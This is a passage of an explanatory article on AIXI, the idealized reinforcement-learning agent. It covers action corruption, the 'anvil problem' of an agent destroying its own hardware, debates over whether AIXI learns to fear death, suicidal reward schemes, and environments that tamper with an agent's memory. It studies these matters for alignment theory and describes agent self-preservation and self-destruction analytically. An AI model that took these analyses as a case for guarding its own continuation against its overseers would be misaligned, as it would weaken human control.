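# Action corruption and free will in AIXI-style models of embedded agents

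## AIXI and what it assumes about its own actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's prior belief about the world. The model combines sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a reference point, an exact description of what an agent with unlimited computing power would do in a world it knows nothing about in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still rates the framework as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but lists gaps in it.

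One of the gaps concerns the agent's own actions. AIXI stands outside its world, and the action its decision rule selects is always the action it sends out. In a physical machine, heat, radiation, damage or tampering can replace the selected action with another. Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, named this action corruption in 2024. Whether AIXI or some relative of it could learn about such a fault and plan around it depends on details of the definition, so the definition comes first.

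### The loop between agent and environment

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent sends out an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$.

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its actions are commands to the wheels, its observations are readings from the bump sensor and the camera, and its reward might be the amount of dust it has just picked up. The record of everything so far, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, is the history. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives a probability for each next action after every possible history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule of the same kind for the other side of the exchange: it gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. As Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement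 Learning*, sets it out, a policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The next percept may depend on the whole past, and the environment may contain traps that no later action can escape, such as a staircase for the cleaner. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, either up to some last step $m$ or with later rewards discounted.

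The placement of the boundary between agent and environment matters. In this example, the action is the command, and the motor, wheels and carpet belong to the environment. A wheel slipping is therefore a fact about $\nu$ and is not evidence against the policy.

### Prediction by weighing programs

The agent does not know which environment it faces. In the 1960s, Solomonoff addressed this problem for prediction without actions by considering every program that could have produced the data and giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose the data so far are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One alternates 0 and 1 forever and takes 10 bits to write. The other prints 010101 and then only ones, and takes 16 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-16}$, a ratio of 64 to 1, and the predicted probability that the next bit is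 0 is 64/65, about 98 per cent. If the next bit is 0, the longer program is ruled out.

The full version includes all programs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer (one that can run any program), $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. The sum leaves out programs that merely extend one it has already counted. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the chance that $U$ prints something starting with $x$ when fair coin flips supply its program.

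This predictor learns fast. If some program generates the true sequence, the predictor's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came next. The sum of the squared errors over the infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac12 \ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a 1,000-bit program that bound is about 347, so the errors must converge to zero.

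No algorithm can compute $M(x)$ exactly, because we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce output starting with $x$. But we can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once its output starts with $x$. The running total never decreases and converges to $M(x)$, but we never know how much is missing. A function $f$ that can be approximated from below in this way is called *lower semicomputable*, which means that there is a computable $\phi(x,k)$ that never decreases as $k$ grows and satisfies $\lim_{k\to\infty}\phi(x,k)=f(x)$.

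The other term, *semimeasure*, allows for programs that print $x$ and then fall silent for ever. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards no continuation of $x$, so the probabilities of the continuations can add up to less than the probability of $x$ itself:

$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{b} \nu(xb), \qquad \nu(\epsilon)\le 1,$$

with $b$ running over the possible next symbols and $\epsilon$ the empty string. An ordinary probability distribution has equality in both places.

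The same predictor, up to a constant factor, can also be defined as a mixture, and this definition generalises better. A *universal mixture* is a weighted sum $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$, where $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and the weights $w_i$ are positive and sum to at most 1. A common choice of weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Since every term in the sum is non-negative, $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$ for every $i$. The mixture therefore assigns each $x$ at least a fixed fraction $w_i$ of the probability that hypothesis $\nu_i$ assigns it, and the results about learning depend on this inequality.

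### Actions as an input that needs no explanation

Solomonoff's predictor is a spectator, whereas an agent influences what it sees. Hutter's step was to give each environment program a second tape, on which it reads the agent's actions. The program's job is to produce percepts from them, and it must do so in the right order, so that a percept at step $t$ depends on actions up to step $t$ and on none after it. Hutter calls such objects chronological semimeasures. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the universal mixture over them is

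$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$. Each environment in the sum assigns probabilities only to the percepts on the left of the double bar, with the actions on the right taken as given.

This shapes how the agent learns. After a history $h_{<t}$, the weight of environment $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

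Suppose two programs start with equal weight, and given the command "forward", one predicts a bump with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The cleaner goes forward and bumps, so the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. The choice to go forward does not itself change the weights. Even a third program that perfectly explained why the cleaner's computer issued "forward" at that moment would gain no weight for it, because the mixture does not score predictions of actions.

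This is sensible for an agent outside its world, and it simplifies the mathematics. Hutter shows that if the true environment is computable, $\xi$'s predictions converge to those of the true environment along the actions taken. He remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in this proof. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes the approach as induction on the percepts only, and reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to it more than to anything else in the theory.

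### The planning tree

With the mixture in hand the definition is short. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected total reward when $\xi$ supplies the probabilities:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

where $V^\pi_\xi$ is the expected value of $r_1+\ldots+r_m$ if the agent follows $\pi$. Written out for a single decision at step $t$, this becomes

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\ldots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

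One reads the AIXI equation from the inside out, starting with the last step. For every possible history up to that step, the agent averages over the last percept and picks the best last action. It then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. Averages and maxima have to alternate in the order in which percepts and actions will occur, because each later action may depend on what the agent has seen by then. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares this to minimax search in games, with averaging in place of the opponent's move. The agent has to look ahead. In Hutter's example, a series of chess games with a reward only at the end of each win, an agent that maximised only the next reward would play terribly.

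For example, suppose the cleaner has two steps left. It stands in a doorway with its brushes running and can choose "forward" or "reverse". Reversing takes it into the hall, where it picks up 2 points of dust, and either command then earns 2 more. Going forward takes it onto a landing at the top of the stairs and earns nothing yet. Given its history, $\xi$ assigns probability 0.6 to the landing being dusty. From the landing, another "forward" earns 9 if it is dusty and 0 if it is clean, while "reverse" earns 2 in either case.

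| First command | Reward now | What the cleaner sees (probability) | Then "forward" | Then "reverse" | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 | hall (1.0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward | 0 | dusty landing (0.6) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Forward | 0 | clean landing (0.4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Reversing first is worth 2 + 2 = 4. Going forward first is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, so AIXI goes forward. The order of operations matters even in this small tree. If the cleaner had to fix both commands before looking at the landing, "forward, forward" would be worth 5.4 and "forward, reverse" would be worth 2. Looking at the landing before choosing the second command therefore adds 6.2 − 5.4 = 0.8.

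Now consider where the 9 and the 2 in the last column come from. They are maxima over an action the cleaner has yet to take. The calculation uses the better of the two later commands as if it were certain to be the one that goes out. Suppose instead that the better command goes out only with probability $q$, and the other one goes out the rest of the time. Going forward first is then worth

$$0.6\,[9q + 2(1-q)] + 0.4\,[2q + 0\,(1-q)] = 1.2 + 5q,$$

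while reversing first is worth 4 as before, since in the hall the second command makes no difference. Below $q = 0.56$ the hall is the better choice. AIXI's formula has no $q$ in it. The maximum amounts to setting $q = 1$ at every future step, whatever has happened in the past.

AIXI can handle errors that occur after a command leaves the agent. If a worn motor sometimes turns a "forward" command into a backward roll, the fault belongs to the environment, and the mixture learns its frequency from the percepts like any other regularity. The difficulty arises when the fault is in the computer that selects the command, and the history records the command that was actually sent. The environment programs take that command as input rather than predicting it, so none of them can gain weight by predicting the error.

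### Histories the agent would not have produced

Such an error also leaves the agent with a history containing an action it would not have chosen. A history is on-policy if the agent's policy could have taken each action at that point in the history, and off-policy otherwise. In the example, AIXI goes forward, so any history that begins with "reverse" is off-policy for it.

Defining AIXI as the best policy under $\xi$ does not determine what it does off-policy, meaning after an action it never takes. A policy's expected reward $V^\pi_\xi$ depends only on the histories it can reach, so if two policies differ only off-policy and one is optimal, the other is too. Wyeth and Hutter note in a footnote to the unrolled formula that an optimal policy may ignore the formula off-policy.

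The gap matters for a physical machine, which can end up off-policy, but not for an agent outside the world, which never does. The obvious repair is to apply the unrolled formula to any history, taking the recorded actions as given and planning as well as possible from there. We call the result naive AIXI. When comparing the intelligence of programs, Hutter similarly overrides a program's past outputs to match the record where they disagree, and leaves its present and future outputs alone. The definition doesn't require this repair, and a different one leads to a different agent.

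"Off-policy" also has a related meaning in reinforcement learning, where it describes learning the value of one policy while following another. Leike explains that this is hard because an agent gets no evidence about what would have happened after actions it did not take. Under suitable conditions, a Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but in general it does not learn the value of the alternatives. If a fault makes such an agent depart from its policy, it may therefore have to plan from a situation it knows little about.

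### An agent that is not in its own list of possible worlds

AIXI cannot, in general, represent a world that contains a machine running AIXI, because every environment in its mixture is lower semicomputable and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that. Choosing an action requires comparing the values of actions, which depend on quantities that one can only approximate from one side, without knowing how much error remains. When two values are close or equal, no finite amount of computation is guaranteed to show whether one is larger.

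Hutter had described AIXI in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* as limit-computable, meaning that some program that can keep revising its answer would eventually settle on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but that a version accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best is. Even this version is harder to compute than the environments in the mixture. AIXI therefore gives no weight to any world that contains a working AIXI, whether that is itself or a second agent. *From AGI to ASI* lists both exclusions as shortcomings and points to recent work by Meulemans and colleagues (2025) that enlarges the class of environments to include such agents.

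AIXI's incomputability is only part of the problem. A real device would run a computable approximation of AIXI, which could appear inside an environment in the mixture. But environment programs would still read the device's commands from an input tape, so even if one contained a model of the device and predicted those commands correctly, its predictions would not affect the update.

### Alexei and Emmy

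*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her brain is made of the same material as everything around her, the world is too large for her to model in full, and which action she takes is itself a fact about that world.

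Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei and AIXI *dualistic* agents: they stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and percepts with it. Emmy is an *embedded* agent, a physical part of the world she acts on, and one that the world can alter. Four features mark her situation. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of parts like those of the environment. (Hutter's early papers also speak of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that the two interact.)

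Leike observes that the dualistic picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, where nothing on the board can reach the hardware. It fails for a robot, though not in every respect. Wyeth argues that some troubles of embedded agents have little to do with their limited computing power. He attributes the risk that the environment might corrupt an agent's code to side channels, which are routes of influence other than the official exchange of actions and percepts. An agent with unlimited computing power could face them too. If he is right, one can study this problem with AIXI's mathematics and leave aside the much harder theory of bounded reasoning. That seems a reasonable bet, though it yields at best a theory of one of the problems embedded agents face.

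### Three questions that go by the name of free will

It is natural to say that Alexei has free will and to wonder whether Emmy does. "Free will" can mean three things here, and AIXI's definition treats them differently.

AIXI can learn whether its outputs affect the world. Every environment program receives the actions as input but need not use them. The mixture includes programs that produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, and these gain weight if their predictions match what AIXI observes. If someone unplugged its output cable, AIXI could discover that its actions had no effect.

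**Can the agent predict its own choices?** AIXI has no occasion to. It holds no probabilities for its actions, and in Wyeth's words it "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them". An agent like Emmy, who models herself as part of the world, may come to know what she will do, and Demski and Garrabrant show how that can disable her planning. Offer her a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If she is certain that she will take the five, then "I take the ten" has probability zero, and the expected gain from taking it is

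$$P(\text{gain}\mid\text{ten}) = \frac{P(\text{gain and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined. She cannot compare an option with an alternative that her own beliefs exclude. Alexei escapes the problem because his choice is an input to the game and his beliefs about the game leave it open.

AIXI assumes that its future actions will be the ones it chooses. It doesn't learn this from experience. The assumption is built into its planning formula, which takes the maximum over later actions. An agent's self-trust is its confidence that it will act as it chooses, so AIXI has complete self-trust by construction.

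The answers can vary independently. A cleaner with its wheels off the ground may choose every command it sends and change nothing. One that follows a fixed timetable can predict each of its commands, and the commands still clean the floor. When radiation flips a bit in the computer that selects the commands, they still move the wheels, but the cleaner has lost control over which command it will send next. That control is the one thing AIXI's planning assumes.

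## Early arguments that AIXI would destroy its own hardware

If AIXI assumes that it will carry out its future choices, a machine running it may see no reason to protect the hardware that makes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this worry in the late 2000s in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, apparently the earliest statement of it. He was answering the claim that anyone with enough computer time could build a working AI out of AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI, which chooses among programs of at most length $l$ that run for at most time $t$ per step. Yudkowsky replied that sooner or later both agents would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", since neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. The worry is now known as the anvil problem, and the quotation opens the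 Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem*.

### Why the anvil might look worth dropping

The environments in AIXI's mixture can differ in what a falling anvil does to the floor, the camera or the reward, but none can model it as affecting the agent's later actions, because those arrive on the input tape whatever happens. *Anvil Problem* says that the definition assumes the maximising action will always be output, even by a machine that has predictably ceased to exist.

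A physics simulation shows how odd the resulting hypotheses are. Suppose a short program $P$ simulates the whole world, including the computer that runs the agent. $P$ is not yet an environment in AIXI's sense, because it takes no input. It needs extra code that reads percepts off the simulated wires leading into the computer and writes each incoming action onto the wires leading out, overriding whatever the simulated physics would have put there. If an anvil flattens the simulated computer but misses the wires, the extra code keeps writing actions onto them, so under this hypothesis destroying the computer does not stop the agent from sending commands.

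That explains why AIXI might not mind the anvil. To drop it, AIXI would need some expected gain, and the usual candidate is information. Return to the robot cleaner, and suppose that a fall down the stairwell would smash its computer. It has 100 steps left, earns 1 point per step on the landing, and has never gone over the edge. Its mixture gives probability 0.9 to losing 5 points in the fall and then carrying on as before, for a total of 95. It gives probability 0.1 to finding thick dust at the bottom, worth 2 points per step, for a total of 200. Going over is then worth

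$$0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 200 = 105.5,$$

against 100 for staying. The cleaner goes over, and in fact earns nothing more.

Both totals assume that the cleaner can still choose its commands. The mixture cannot represent uncertainty about that, but it can contain programs in which the rewards stop after the fall for some other reason. If such programs have probability $p$, going over is worth $(1-p)\times 105.5$, and the cleaner stays on the landing once $p$ exceeds about 5 per cent. AIXI can therefore avoid death without understanding what it is, provided it believes strongly enough that reward ends there. Much of the argument since has been over whether AIXI could acquire that belief.

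Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI *will* drop the anvil goes further than this reasoning. Wyeth complains that he has never seen the anvil problem argued very rigorously. He accepts that we can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but says this doesn't prove it would destroy itself. He adds that an approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its hardware, and might defend it simply because it could see that the hardware works to increase its reward.

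### Rob and Xia

Rob Bensinger developed the worry into a full argument in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI whose views are not necessarily Hutter's. Rob's objection is broader than the anvil problem. He says such an agent treats the world as a machine for producing its experiences. It can learn a great deal about that machine without ever representing the idea that its own decisions come from a part of it. Even a sensor that read out the contents of its memory chips would not help, because AIXI would learn to predict the readings but still plan as if damage to the chips could not affect what it remembers or does next.

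Xia proposes shaping AIXI's behaviour instead of correcting its beliefs. If AIXI loses a little reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil, and regains some as it moves away from the rim of a volcano, Xia argues, it will learn to avoid danger without having to understand death. Rob objects in *The Problem with AIXI* that punishment is too late once the anvil has landed. It has to come before the damage, and some dangers give no warning. Punishing every approach to a cliff is fine for an agent whose job is to cure cancer, but an agent that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong motor movement can destroy it.

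Xia then proposes letting AIXI learn about its hardware from tampering that does no lasting harm. For example, the engineers could hold a magnet to fuse 32 and let AIXI see that its right arm slows down. Under this proposal, enough such lessons, combined with rewards and punishments, would give AIXI a correct model of its own hardware, and the engineers could then release it.

Rob raises three objections. First, AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If it expects them to overlook some exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to keep away. Second, such lessons teach AIXI to avoid small, temporary penalties. They don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and the obvious way to test that hypothesis is to jump. Xia suggests increasing the penalties step by step until AIXI extrapolates to an enormous one. Rob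 replies that for this to work, the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever hope for, and avoiding it might then govern everything the agent does. Third, AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. When nobody is there, a good Bayesian would go to the edge to check, and would find that no punishment came.

These objections weaken the punishment button argument more than the magnet argument. The arm's slowing near a magnet is a physical regularity that doesn't depend on what the programmers think or whether they are in the room. Rob can answer the magnet argument only with his original complaint, that AIXI would record the slow arm as a fact about arms. If the magnet changed which command the computer selected, AIXI's mixture would take the altered command as given, and AIXI would learn nothing from the alteration.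 Wyeth's later training proposal relies on this kind of tampering, but for an agent that treats its record of past actions differently.

### Can AIXI expect its experiences to end?

Xia also proposes patches meant to put death among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI usually counts rewards only up to some last step, so Xia asks whether reaching that step is equivalent to dying. Rob answers that the programmer fixes the last step in advance, while an accident can happen at any time. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis in which reward continues after a reliable sign of imminent death. Rob replies that nobody can write down that rule without listing in advance every sequence of camera pixels that might come just before death.

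Xia suggests starting AIXI off in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob objects that if this prospect is so terrible that AIXI never tests the false belief, it may also frighten the agent off other things. If AIXI does test its beliefs, he thinks it will eventually work out that humans had only put it in a simulated hell for a while.

The most serious suggestion is to admit programs that halt, or that print only a special DEATH symbol from some point on. These are easy to define, and "the machine supplying my experiences stops running" fairly describes what an anvil does. Rob objects that these programs are less simple than the alternatives. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then prints DEATH forever needs a rule it has never used before, while some shorter program reproduces the same past and carries on. Xia points out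 that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the best predictions is 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. Rob accepts the example but says that real experience is nothing like it, because in AIXI's past every run of zeros has eventually given way to a one, and every punishment has stopped. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a run of strange accidents with a toaster, and asks how likely it is that making toast will end the universe.

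To put rough numbers on Rob's point, suppose there are only two programs, one that carries on and one that needs $k$ extra bits for its rule about death. The second has probability $p = 2^{-k}/(1+2^{-k})$. The cleaner at the stairwell needed $p$ above about 5 per cent to stay on the landing. With $k=4$, $p$ is 5.9 per cent, but with $k=5$ it is only 3 per cent. A rule of any real complexity would put $p$ far below the threshold.

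But how much complexity the rule adds depends on what AIXI has already learned, which seems to weaken Rob's case. If AIXI has watched falling weights smash cameras and has seen that smashed cameras send no pictures, a program that models this regularity would need a special rule only to exempt AIXI's own camera. The prospect of blank percepts with no reward would deter AIXI as well as the prospect of death. One reader of the dialogue imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share data. Each time one was destroyed, AIXI would lose the ability to see and act in that place, and it could extrapolate to the loss of them all.

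Rob anticipates something like this. AIXI, he says, might learn that a broken camera or motor is bad for it and still expect to manage without its body, perhaps by moving objects directly. He compares this to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete destruction frees it. This extrapolation is possible, but it isn't obviously the shortest one, and neither Rob nor Xia shows which program would get the most weight.

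In their last exchange, Xia argues that AIXI's mixture contains every computable hypothesis, so it must contain the theory of a well-designed physical reasoner, and AIXI will come to rely on that theory if it predicts better. Rob replies that the theory gains weight only by predicting percepts. He says that for each program that gets the physics of self-damage right, simpler programs agree with it about everything AIXI has seen so far and go wrong only afterwards. He proposes instead an agent with *bridge hypotheses*, which are adjustable beliefs about how its experiences relate to physical events in a world that contains it. He has no mathematics for such an agent. Xia objects that it may be worse than AIXI, and Rob calls that a reasonable worry.

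### Hutter's reply, and pain

Wyeth reports that Hutter has never accepted the anvil problem and always insisted in their conversations that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter's reason is that for most of history people believed in a soul separate from the body, and this same kind of dualism did them little harm. He expects an agent to build a model of itself by watching itself act. Someone writing on paper sees the hand, the pen and the words, and AIXI could likewise learn about its hardware through its camera, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

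One objection is that people who believed in souls also felt pain, which gave them a strong reason to avoid injury whatever they thought about the mind. People who cannot feel pain are much worse at avoiding injury. Some poke themselves in the eye as a joke and go blind, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on a damaged foot until they lose the leg to infection. If human caution comes from pain, it is weak evidence of what a dualist would do without pain.

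Wyeth responds that AIXI can have pain too. Its designers have to specify its rewards anyway, and they can fit its body with sensors that lower the reward when a part strains or overheats. AIXI can learn to avoid these signals long before it understands what they mean, and without anyone explaining to it what its body is.

This seems right, though incomplete, and it makes the human analogy fairer to Hutter. It also makes Rob's mountain rescuer relevant again, since pain helps only against dangers that hurt before they kill. Pain may also give no warning of action corruption, because the arm's sensors may register nothing when radiation flips a bit in the computer that selects the commands. Wyeth and Hutter eventually traced their disagreement to their different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

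### Two games that AIXItl cannot win

An agent's hardware can also put the agent at a disadvantage even when it is undamaged. Nate Soares of MIRI described two games in which AIXItl does badly because other agents can observe or inspect the machine that runs it. He chose AIXItl because it could in principle be built, unlike AIXI.

In the Heating Up game, a robot can either cooperate or exploit, and its partner Omega can either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If the robot exploits a cooperating Omega, it gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1 whatever the robot does. Exploiting requires a long computation, which heats the robot's processor. Omega measures the temperature and defects if and only if the processor heats up. A sensible robot would therefore keep its processor cool, cooperate and get 2 points. But AIXItl runs a vast number of programs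 at every step and cannot stop, so its processor is always hot. Omega therefore always defects, and AIXItl gets 1 point.

One reader suggested that a robot could run hot in every round and still cooperate, so that Omega would eventually learn nothing from its temperature. Soares replied that his Omega is openly committed to punishing heat, so the way to win is to stay cool. Wyeth has objected to a more basic step, treating AIXItl as a direct approximation of AIXI. He notes that AIXItl is guaranteed to be superior only to programs that come with a proof of good performance, and AIXItl is not such a program itself. No source code implements AIXI either, so the complaint that AIXI cannot change its source code is hard to make precise. On that view, Heating Up reveals a flaw in one computable design. The game also penalises thinking itself, so any agent that had to think hard to discover that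 it should stay cool would incur the same penalty, at least until it had learned this.

Soares's other case is about commitment. It is set in Botworld, a toy universe laid out as a grid, where a robot's program is a physical part of the robot that others can inspect. The robot carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if the robot commits in advance, which Omega checks by reading the first eight registers of the robot's computer. They must hold a program that will plainly drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. A short hand-written program can set its registers this way and get the $100 cargo. AIXItl cannot, however many times it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its next action, and the others are part of the machinery that runs it.

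One could connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, but Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and that almost nothing is known about how it would behave. A reader proposed a way round this: let AIXItl output whole programs, and have the machine save a backup, run each program to the end and then restore AIXItl. Soares agreed that some variant of this could probably win, but thought it a backwards way to study agents that change themselves. A robot that always did exactly what AIXItl chose would still lose the game, so the loss does not depend on an error in the agent's actions. As with the anvil, the machinery behind the choices affects the outcome, but AIXItl's plans cover only the choices.

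### Death as missing probability

Rob and Xia argued as if AIXI's mixture would need an amendment before it could include the end of experience. In fact it already contains programs that fall silent for ever, which is why its predictions can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to read the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. For an environment $\nu$, the chance of death at step $t$ is

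$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If an environment gives probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 to the only two possible percepts, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no percept comes. An agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so without a percept it takes no next action and the interaction ends.

This definition gives death a value that the designer did not specify. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability went to a "dead" percept that repeats forever with a reward of 0. Their proof uses the value function that adds up rewards step by step, which Leike and Hutter had shown is not equivalent to AIXI's older, unrolled formula once probabilities can go missing. Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards.

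Suppose the cleaner has ten steps left, can earn 0.4 points at each, and can throw itself down the stairs and die at once. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount, but here the plan that ends in death avoids the subtraction.

| Reward scale | Ten more steps of cleaning | Immediate death | The better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
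| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 0 | Clean |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.6) = −6 | 0 | Die |
| −1 to 0, with an explicit dead state whose reward also shifts to −1 | −6 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | Clean |

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, and some action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes one. They tentatively suggest that designers might use this as a safety device by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

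AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving misleads it about the risk of death. A safe environment can predict the same percepts as a risky one, in the same proportions, but never end. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe environment gains weight because it gave a higher probability to what happened. Only the agent's death could favour the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. If the risky environment kills with probability 0.1 at each step and both environments start with equal weight, AIXI initially estimates the danger at 5 per cent. After 20 steps, the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one has fallen to $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and the estimate is about 1 per cent, although the real risk is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the danger along its actual sequence of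 actions tends to zero.

AIXI can keep believing in a danger it has never tested. In one example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it collects no evidence that jumping is harmless, so it can go on believing indefinitely that a jump would be fatal.

So Rob was wrong to think it nearly impossible for such an agent to expect its own end, and no DEATH symbol needs to be added. However, the theorems do not show that AIXI would come to fear death, which still depends on which programs fit its experience most simply. The theorems also define death as the end of percepts. A machine with a damaged processor may still receive percepts while sending out commands it did not choose, so it would count as alive, and its planning formula would still assume that it is in control.

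### When the world can rewrite the agent's memory

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring instead removed the barrier between agent and environment one piece at a time. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) let the environment read and write the agent's code. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) exposed only the agent's memory to the environment. The agent in the second paper acts on whatever history its memory currently contains, which may differ from what happened.

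The agent has one way to check its record for tampering. Because it knows its own policy, it can use the stored percepts to work out what it would have done at each step and compare that with the recorded action. The hardened AIXI of later work recomputes past choices in the same way. A mismatch shows that the record was altered, unless actions can also be corrupted, in which case the record may be accurate and the action itself may have been altered.

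The check also misses a great deal of tampering. Suppose the environment lets a history grow for ten steps, then cuts off the last five and changes the final percept that remains. Every remaining action is still one the agent would have chosen, so the history passes the check, and the environment can repeat this forever. A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that even with one, an agent that maximises reward can be deceived endlessly. In some environments it eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, and an environment that can predict its actions can write false histories containing the actions it would have chosen. An agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to deceive because its actions never become predictable in this way. Orseau and Ring expect that no environment could fool it more than a finite number of times. These claims about agents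 with clocks rest on informal arguments, not full proofs.

They do prove that an unreliable memory can make it worthwhile to act at random. In one example, an environment with two actions resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps. From then on, the agent earns 1 point whenever its action differs from the one it took at the second step. Otherwise it earns nothing and the environment resets its memory again. A deterministic agent is in the same state each time, so it repeats the same action and never earns a point. An agent that tosses a coin earns about half a point per step. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the deterministic agent, because nothing in its memory indicates that it should change its action.

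Orseau and Ring end with a problem for any agent that recomputes its past actions. If the environment could also change the agent's code, the agent could no longer check old actions against its present policy, because its earlier version might have had a different policy.

### When the world computes the whole agent

In a companion paper on what they called space-time embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring gave up the separation between agent and environment altogether. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents their model as a response to three unrealistic features of AIXI's framework: perfect memory, enormous computing resources and the inability to modify itself. In the new model, the environment runs the agent and produces its next version at each step, including both its program and its hardware. The agent may be unchanged, improved or destroyed.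 Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent and its observation of the environment have merged.

Write $\pi_t$ for the complete agent that exists at step $t$, and $\rho$ for the probability that the environment turns one sequence of agents into the next. The value of a sequence so far is

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big],$$

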